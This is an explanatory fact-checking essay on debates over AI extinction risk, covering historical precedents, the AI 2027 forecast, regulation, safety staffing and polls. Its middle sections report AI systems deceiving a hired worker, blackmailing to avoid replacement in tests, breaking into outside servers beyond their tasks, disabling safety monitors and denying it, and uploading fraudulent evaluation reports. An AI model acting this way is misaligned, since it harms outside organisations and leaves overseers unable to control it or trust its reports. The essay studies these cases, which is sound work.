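Both could be right about different systems. A bank that miscalculates interest on every account has a serious problem, but an office can fix its booking software after it fails. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that people overspent on minor systems, but it is little evidence about the major ones, because their owners nearly all repaired them. Calling Y2K a false alarm is *misleading as worded*, because the bug was real and nobody knows how much damage it would have done if left unrepaired.

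The ozone layer is a much clearer precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later phased out nearly all production.

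In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled what would have happened if governments had not cut emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals, and found that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. According to a United Nations assessment, ozone should now recover to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The claim that ozone depletion was a failed prediction of doom is *false*. Molina and Rowland predicted what would happen if emissions continued. Scientists then measured the damage as it began, and governments cut the emissions.

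Still, people can't credit the warnings every time a predicted disaster fails to happen. The ozone case is convincing because scientists knew the chemistry and could check it against atmospheric measurements. With Y2K, we know only that people made repairs and that little went wrong at New Year. If nothing terrible has happened with AI by 2040, people will probably argue again about whether the warnings prevented a disaster or were mistaken, unless those who warn of one say in advance what they would expect to see along the way.

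### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company. In March 2027 the company's AI becomes better than the best human programmers, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. In one of the story's two endings, people slow down and keep control of AI. In the other, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, so the common summary that *AI 2027* predicts our deaths in 2027 is false.

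| Forecast in AI 2027 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66% in November 2025 |
| AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Mid-2025 | The best models had reached about 81% by the end of 2025 |
| AI makes the leading company's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Early 2026 | METR's findings at Anthropic imply about 60% by October 2026, on a broader measure |
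| AI outperforms the best human programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |

The 60% is a rough calculation from METR's estimates. Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have improved about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help:

1.9 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.6

METR's uncertainty was wide, so this shows only that the scenario was in the right region.

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario had AI overtaking the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028.

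Their forecasts have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and his co-authors tended to expect later dates. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". The group's new model, published in December, put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old one had. In the spring of 2026, after a run of strong results, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier by more than a year.

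Forecasters are supposed to change their dates in response to evidence, so the delays aren't a retraction, though critics have treated them as one. The claim that AI 2027 has failed is *unsupported* because it's too early to say. "AI 2027 is coming true" is *misleading as worded*, because events have lagged behind the scenario on most measurable things and its most important predictions are for dates still to come. Even if every prediction so far had been correct, that would support only the scenario's account of how fast AI improves, not its account of the deaths in 2030.

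### Who picks the precedents?

People choose precedents after they know how events turned out, so they can find one to mock either doubters or enthusiasts. Great Aviation Quotes' collection has examples of both. In May 1782 the French astronomer Lalande called it "entirely impossible" for people to rise into the air and float there, but a balloon carried two men over Paris eighteen months later. In 1864 Victor Hugo wrongly expected the balloon to abolish every frontier and make armies vanish.

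The cases in this debate, plus Hugo's, fill all four possible combinations:

| | It happened | It didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody predicted it | Damage to the ozone layer | Ehrlich's famines; Hugo's end of armies |
| Somebody dismissed it | Atomic power; aeroplanes | The burning of the atmosphere |

The last combination is probably by far the most common, but hardly anyone collects examples of it. Every year engineers and physicists reject perpetual-motion machines and other inventions that don't work, and few people write about these correct rejections. Suppose that experts dismissed 1,000 ideas in the past century and were wrong about 20. A book about those 20 could convince readers that experts are usually wrong when they dismiss an idea, even though the error rate would be 2%.

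A fair test would first define a type of statement, such as published claims by specialists that a named technology was impossible or at least fifty years away. Researchers would then collect every such claim, or a random sample, without knowing which had come true, before counting the errors. They would test warnings the same way, but would also need a rule for scoring warnings about disasters that people may have prevented.

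Richard Albright came close to this in 2002, when he checked a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 thought very likely by the end of the century. He judged the whole list, so his result is a real success rate. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but for computers and communications the rate was about 80%. Nobody has a comparable list of warnings about human extinction. On such a list, every prediction that had come due would count as a failure, for the reason already given.

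A single precedent is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Wilbur Wright was a leading expert and was still badly wrong about the near future of his own work, so "the experts think it's far off" doesn't settle the question. Hinton, also a leading expert, was just as wrong in the other direction when he made his prediction about radiologists. Both examples are good reasons to widen the range of estimates about AI, but not to move the whole range up or down.

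We can't use precedents to determine which experts are wrong now. Anyone who calls Yann LeCun today's Rutherford has assumed that the danger is real, because the comparison only fits if it is. Comparing Hinton to the Y2K consultants assumes the opposite. Either side could find a precedent in Hinton's own career. He was right to persist with neural networks during the decades when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end, but he was wrong when he later told hospitals to stop training radiologists.

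## Did AI systems do what the best-known stories say?

Both sides also tell stories about what AI systems have already done. These stories are persuasive because they don't need a comparison with atoms or aeroplanes. Five of them have circulated for years. The central event never happened in three of them, and in the other two it happened with more human help than most retellings mention.

### Facebook's bargaining chatbots

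In the summer of 2017, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. Facebook had described the experiment in a blog post that June, and the research paper followed two days later. For the paper, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which people bargained over books, hats and balls. They trained chatbots to imitate these conversations, then had them practise against each other for points.

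When both bots in a practice conversation kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The bots earned points for good deals but none for writing proper English, which is why their messages could end up looking eerie in print. The researchers didn't report how often this happened. To prevent it, they let only one bot learn and kept retraining it on the human conversations.

The claim that Facebook shut its chatbots down because they had invented a language is *false*. The researchers changed the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, as Kahn (2026) confirms in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces how the story changed. On 14 July, the website Co.Design reported that Facebook had decided to make its bots use plain English.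 By the end of the month, The Independent and others were reporting a shutdown. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

Some of the bots feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise", a more interesting result that the retellings left out. The bots learned this tactic, which nobody had programmed, because it earned points.

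### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The story of GPT-4 lying to a worker comes from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, was checking whether an early version of the model could gather resources and copy itself. During one test, the model needed somebody to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle.

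The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through ARC's notes later that year and found that a researcher had done much of the task for GPT-4. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so the researcher operated the websites for it. The researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit.

The claim that GPT-4 deceived a hired worker is *accurate*, and nothing OpenAI published suggests that anyone told it to lie. The common version in which GPT-4 found and hired the worker by itself is *false*. OpenAI described a single example, which isn't enough to estimate how often the model would lie. Most retellings also omit ARC's overall finding that the model was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own.

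### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a conference of the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes ordered it to spare one, which deprived it of points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used.

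The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still thought the outcome plausible. The behaviour therefore never occurred, and the claim is *false*. Some retellings were even less accurate, because readers could take them to mean that a real person had died.

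The idea behind the thought experiment is sound. A system that learns from points may find a way to earn them that its designers didn't want. OpenAI gives a harmless real example, a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

### Google's Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI program had adapted "on its own" to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". A Google executive said on the show that after very little prompting in Bengali, the system could translate all of the language.

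Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face soon pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, the underlying model, from a year earlier. Bengali made up about 0.026% of PaLM's training text. That is a tiny share of a huge amount:

0.026% × 780 billion tokens ≈ 200 million tokens

The claim that Google's model taught itself a language it had never seen is false. Google said it had trained the model only to continue text in many languages, including Bengali, and not to translate or answer questions. Learning to do those things from that training would still be impressive.

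### Claude and the engineer

Anthropic itself reported the blackmail, in the document on abilities and risks that it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its testers invented a company and had the model act as an assistant there. They let it read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

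Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values. But the testers had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic wrote that when Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

"Claude blackmailed an engineer" is *misleading as worded*, because the engineer was a fictional character in a test scenario. The wording also wrongly suggests that only Claude behaves this way. In June 2025 Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%.

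### The incidents of 2026

When Anthropic published those results, it said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, so sceptics could reply that AI misbehaves only in laboratories. That reply was already too broad, and it became untenable in 2026. Just a month after Anthropic published the results, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything.

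OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had meant them to work separately and offline. Instead they shared information, reached the internet and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's customers and products were unaffected. Philip Ball was right that the engineers had turned safeguards down, but the engineers had not allowed the agents to go online.

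Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent pursuing a test too aggressively, while many headlines described an escape, which suggests a system trying to get free. OpenAI's findings support the magazine's description. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have counted, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that it wouldn't be enough. The break-in didn't improve their scores.

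OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the agents for similar cheating, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some work on its most advanced models.

In the other well-known case, an internal OpenAI agent was carrying out an ordinary request to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent, which also lacked the safeguards of the public products, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency took another day and a half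 to notice the email.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information or deleted any data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was thought to be involved "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He still called the hack unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the hack might have affected three other government systems. People who hear that "an AI hacked Medicare" may imagine stolen medical records, but neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any.

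*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two more that the company published four days later. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (Engadget) covers one that OpenAI had decided not to publish because it resembled the others. The table gives examples from all three articles.

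| Date in 2026 | Task | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| From mid-May | Unclear | Made over 15,000 edits to a German coding forum |
| June | Research | Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission |
| 26 June | A test task | Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided |
| 3 October | Fixing a testing system | Switched off security alerts |
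| 6 October | Copying code from another project | Removed a safety monitor, then denied it |
| 6 October | Grading an evaluation | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings |

The headline about agents disabling their own monitors omits that the agent in the first October case had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It may have switched off the alerts because it took that instruction too far. That wouldn't explain the other agent's false denial. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for either case. It did not rate them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

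Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. It disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) also mentions an intrusion by a Meta model.

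The claim that AI misbehaves only in laboratories is *false*. Most of these cases began in a company's training or testing, but the servers and websites involved belonged to other people. The two cases of weakened monitoring arose during everyday coding work at OpenAI. One can still defend the narrower claim that the two best-documented intrusions involved internal models with weaker safeguards than the models the public uses.

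### Role-play or early warning?

Critics of the Claude experiment say the model was playing a role, because blackmail is the obvious next scene in a story with an affair and an imminent replacement. Kahn makes a similar argument about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some posts in early 2026 called for private channels that people couldn't read. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction and, as Batra noted, news coverage of his own chatbots. Some of the Moltbook evidence didn't come from bots. A researcher who checked the three most widely shared screenshots linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

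In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticized the methods used in research on AI scheming. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions and less talk of what a model "wants".

Researchers who run such tests reply that the scenarios are supposed to be extreme, just as car makers stage crashes to find weaknesses before a customer does. Anthropic also has some evidence against the simplest form of the role-play view. In its June 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. A critic can answer that stating the situation was real may itself have been part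 of the role, and the experiment can't rule that out.

This dispute matters less for judging harm after the incidents of 2026. The agents at Hugging Face sometimes called themselves a "swarm", which may well echo science fiction, but they were running code on real servers. Kahn, who is sceptical of the Moltbook panic, accepts that the difference between imitating a plot and actually plotting may become "somewhat moot" once bots can act on people's computers.

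The dispute still matters for predicting what AI will do next. Tests had shown for years that AI systems cheat when cheating is rewarded, and the 2026 incidents described above confirmed that this also happens in real systems. They did not confirm the blackmail result, because none of them involved blackmail or an attempt to avoid replacement.

### Why 84% is not a rate for ordinary use

People sometimes repeat the Claude result as though the model blackmailed 84% of its users. The figure applies only to runs of one scenario, which Anthropic had designed to produce the behaviour. For ordinary use, we would also need to know how often such a situation comes up:

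rate in ordinary use = how often the situation comes up × how often the model misbehaves in it

If one job in a million involved a plan to replace the model, a compromising secret and no other way to avoid being replaced, and the 84% blackmail rate applied exactly, the model would attempt blackmail in 0.84 jobs per million. The rate probably wouldn't be the same, since it changed between versions of Anthropic's experiment.

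Even a tiny failure rate can produce many incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If one run in 100,000 went seriously wrong, a billion runs would include 10,000 such failures. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The problem therefore isn't confined to two famous cases, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many runs could have reached an outside system.

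Counts from public use are also hard to interpret. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 incidents related to scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X, or about 0.4%. People are more likely to post a conversation when something strange happens, so the share in ordinary use could be far lower. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold in six months, but more people were also using agents and looking out for such behaviour.

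A test can also miss problems. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 appeared to, the test will understate how often it misbehaves in the same situation in real use. Testers can examine only the situations they think of. Researchers at OpenAI write that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, so they also look for signs of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations.

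### From break-ins to extinction

The incidents support the second step of the argument for alarm, that nobody can reliably control what such systems aim at. OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and it learned of the Medicare breach weeks later. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and they didn't need hostility or a wish to survive to carry out the attacks.

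None of the cases shows that AI could kill everyone, or how likely that is. The reported harm was stolen data, unauthorised changes and the cost of cleaning up. Once OpenAI understood what was happening at Hugging Face, it stopped the test runs and locked the main model away, and there is no report that the agents were able to prevent this. Extinction would require systems that people could no longer stop, with the means to kill billions. The limited damage doesn't prove that AI is safe either, because the argument for alarm is about far more capable systems. Jacob Coxon answered CNN's question about extinction by pointing to the Hugging Face break-in. That was a real example of losing control for several days, but he still had to explain how a later system would go on to kill everyone.

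## Are the claims about regulation, safety spending, distraction and public opinion true?

After the break-ins of 2026, many people asked who was supposed to supervise the AI companies. Campaigners often answer that a sandwich shop faces more regulation than the companies do. Both sides repeat several other claims like this one about how society is responding to AI. These claims are easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because the laws and polls already exist.

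### Sandwiches and superintelligence

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, often uses the sandwich comparison. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) quotes him calling AI "less regulated than sandwiches—basically not regulated at all". He explained that anyone opening a sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check the kitchen, but a company can release superintelligence without asking anybody. Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, added "in the United States" in brackets, a limit that is easily left out when the claim is repeated. Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence*, a newspaper column from June 2025, made the same point about New York's taco carts, whose owners need a licence, a food safety course and an inspection.

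They are right about the rules for food. The table compares New York City's rules for a sandwich shop with the rules for the largest AI developers.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Official approval needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City food permit | In force | Permit, trained supervisor, inspections | Yes |
| US federal law | No general AI safety law | Government review of new models is voluntary | No |
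| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Promises of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | No |

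To regulate AI, the federal government mostly relies on laws that Congress wrote for other industries and purposes, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) complain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The administration still hadn't published the framework in September, when an advocacy group asked for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials do intervene in the companies' business, even without a statute written for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything his predecessor had proposed.

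The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September "creates no new regulatory requirements", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding. Deadlines have since been added. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. But companies can drop voluntary promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes a finding that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. The finding comes from Tegmark's institute, which wants binding rules.

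State law has changed the most since Tegmark spoke. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws start in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the New York law's definitions. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way such an incident could happen.

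The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest company in the top category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn what they contain.

The EU AI Act is stricter, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents that companies must report, but the guidelines aren't binding. Neither is the code of practice that OpenAI and others signed. Still, the comparison with sandwich shops fails in Europe, because most shops there only have to register with the local authority and can open before being inspected.

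The claim that a sandwich shop needs official approval and an AI model doesn't is *accurate* in the United States. Tegmark's "basically not regulated at all" is *accurate but out of date*, because California's law took effect a few weeks after he said it. He also told Tech Brew that AI companies have exemptions that no other companies have. That is overstated, since ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection apply to them too.

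The comparison is also less useful than it sounds. Health inspectors know what to look for, such as rats or a warm refrigerator, but AI inspectors would first have to develop a test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control, because no agreed test exists.

### How many people work on AI safety?

Campaigners often say that only a few hundred people in the world work on AI safety. This is *accurate but out of date*. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours roughly estimated that 400 people, with a range of 200 to 1,000, were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 staff at organisations that work explicitly on AI safety. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy and similar subjects.

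The other common figure, that safety makes up 2% of AI research, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. It counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, or around 2% of all AI papers. Its definition was much broader than that of 80,000 Hours and took in work on making ordinary systems more reliable and easier to interpret. A quick division shows how different the two definitions are:

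30,000 papers ÷ 6 years ÷ 400 people = 12.5 papers per person per year

Hardly anyone publishes that much, so most of those papers must have come from people whom 80,000 Hours didn't count. A speaker who says that "only a few hundred people, or 2% of the field" work on safety is mixing a count of people with a share of papers. The 2% is *accurate* as a share of papers published up to 2022, but *unsupported* as a share of today's research, partly because AI companies do a lot of work that they never publish.

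Neither number measures spending. 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020, when companies were already spending billions on making AI more capable. Later figures are hard to get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. METR's abandoned check at Anthropic would have given an outsider a rare look at how a leading company divides its computing power.

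Any figure for the share of spending that goes to safety would depend on what counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could truthfully report a large share by counting such training, and a critic a tiny one by excluding it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

One premise of the sceptical argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on the public and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025.

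Three online experiments, with plans registered in advance, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms. They included a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate social effects such as bias, or praised its benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much various risks worried them. If the distraction theory were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

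The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but didn't change concern about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. An experiment can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, but with so many participants, a large drop in concern about immediate harms would have been hard to miss.

The experiments measured how individuals felt shortly after reading some headlines. They did not test whether years of such coverage have the same effect, or whether it changes how institutions divide limited time and money. A reader can worry about extinction and bias at the same time, but a legislature has only so many days in session, and a foundation can't grant the same money to two projects. The distraction theory is most plausible for these limited resources, but nobody has tested it properly there.

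The available evidence on lawmakers is anecdotal. California's governor signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children. The legislature doesn't seem to have forgotten about present harms, though we can't know what else it might have passed. But laws like New York's have a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so they do nothing about a biased hiring program.

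Some critics use "distraction" for a subtler complaint about the quality of the discussion, which an experiment on headlines can't refute. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, accepts in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that an AI could break out of its container, as that has already happened. But he objects to scenarios in which it goes on to design a supervirus, because he thinks they mainly express fear and don't point to realistic changes in policy.

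The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is *unsupported*. The best evidence contradicts it for the public's short-term worries, and there is too little evidence to judge it for laws and funding.

### Is the warning a sales pitch?

People who suspect that extinction warnings are marketing usually have one of two motives in mind. AI companies might want to attract investors, since a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful. Or the largest companies might want frightened governments to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

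Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share offering set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. American companies have to tell investors about serious risks and face lawsuits if they don't, so the warning could reflect sincere belief or legal caution.

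In December 2026 Axios wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits on competition. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted this and added that perhaps the companies only wanted to "cement their market position and block new competitors". The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout makes a more detailed case in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), pointing out that companies have accompanied their warnings with requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a special regulator of their own and an end to state laws on AI. All three would benefit them greatly. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would also need immunity from collusion laws, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could be illegal.

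AI companies have often fought regulation, which we would not expect if they wanted it to keep out rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI later proposed making any federal requirements entirely voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. The laws that passed also exempt small competitors. New York's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

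Lobbying against rules is weaker evidence against the other motive, because a company can gain from sounding powerful and still not want a regulator. The industry is also divided. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that AI companies and their boosters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 American elections. A political group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed candidates who wanted strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

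The record of who has warned about extinction also fits badly with the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had a very successful product to sell, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have mostly dismissed the danger, though they would gain as much as anyone from making AI sound powerful. A cynic could reply that Altman used the fear to attract money and researchers while OpenAI was small, then dropped it when it became inconvenient. That may be true of him, but it would mean that the warnings became less useful as the industry grew.

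Employees who resign are the hardest to explain with this theory. Jacob Coxon left before his equity had vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the main writer of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Both men could be mistaken about the danger, but they weren't advertising for their employers.

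The claim that extinction warnings in general are industry marketing is *false*, because many come from academics, campaigners and former employees who want the companies to stop. The narrower claim that executives exaggerate the danger for profit is *unsupported*. Establishing their motives would take internal documents or testimony, and a warning can be correct even if it is self-interested.

### How fast do Americans want AI to go?

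Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. He describes them as polls of American adults, but two sampled only registered voters.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the *use* of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
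| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
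| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet their totals differ by 22 percentage points. Their margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow or stop AI "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason and makes the pause sound temporary. CBS offered slowing down or stopping with no reason or end date, and less than half as many people chose to stop.

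The other three polls had no questions about what anyone should do. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they expect China to continue. Party also matters more in some polls than in others. Among Republicans, 54% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop.

Adults agree more on goals for AI than on the speed of its development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's finding that eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares in both parties. That doesn't settle how the government should do it, and 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

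A poll from June 2026 shows how much the alternatives on offer can change an answer. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours government oversight of AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's:

- When the alternative was no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%.
- When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, the ban lost by 21% to 66%.

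A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the 63%, and an opponent the 21%. The institute interprets the result as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated, which is fair. It published the full wording of its questions, so readers can check them.

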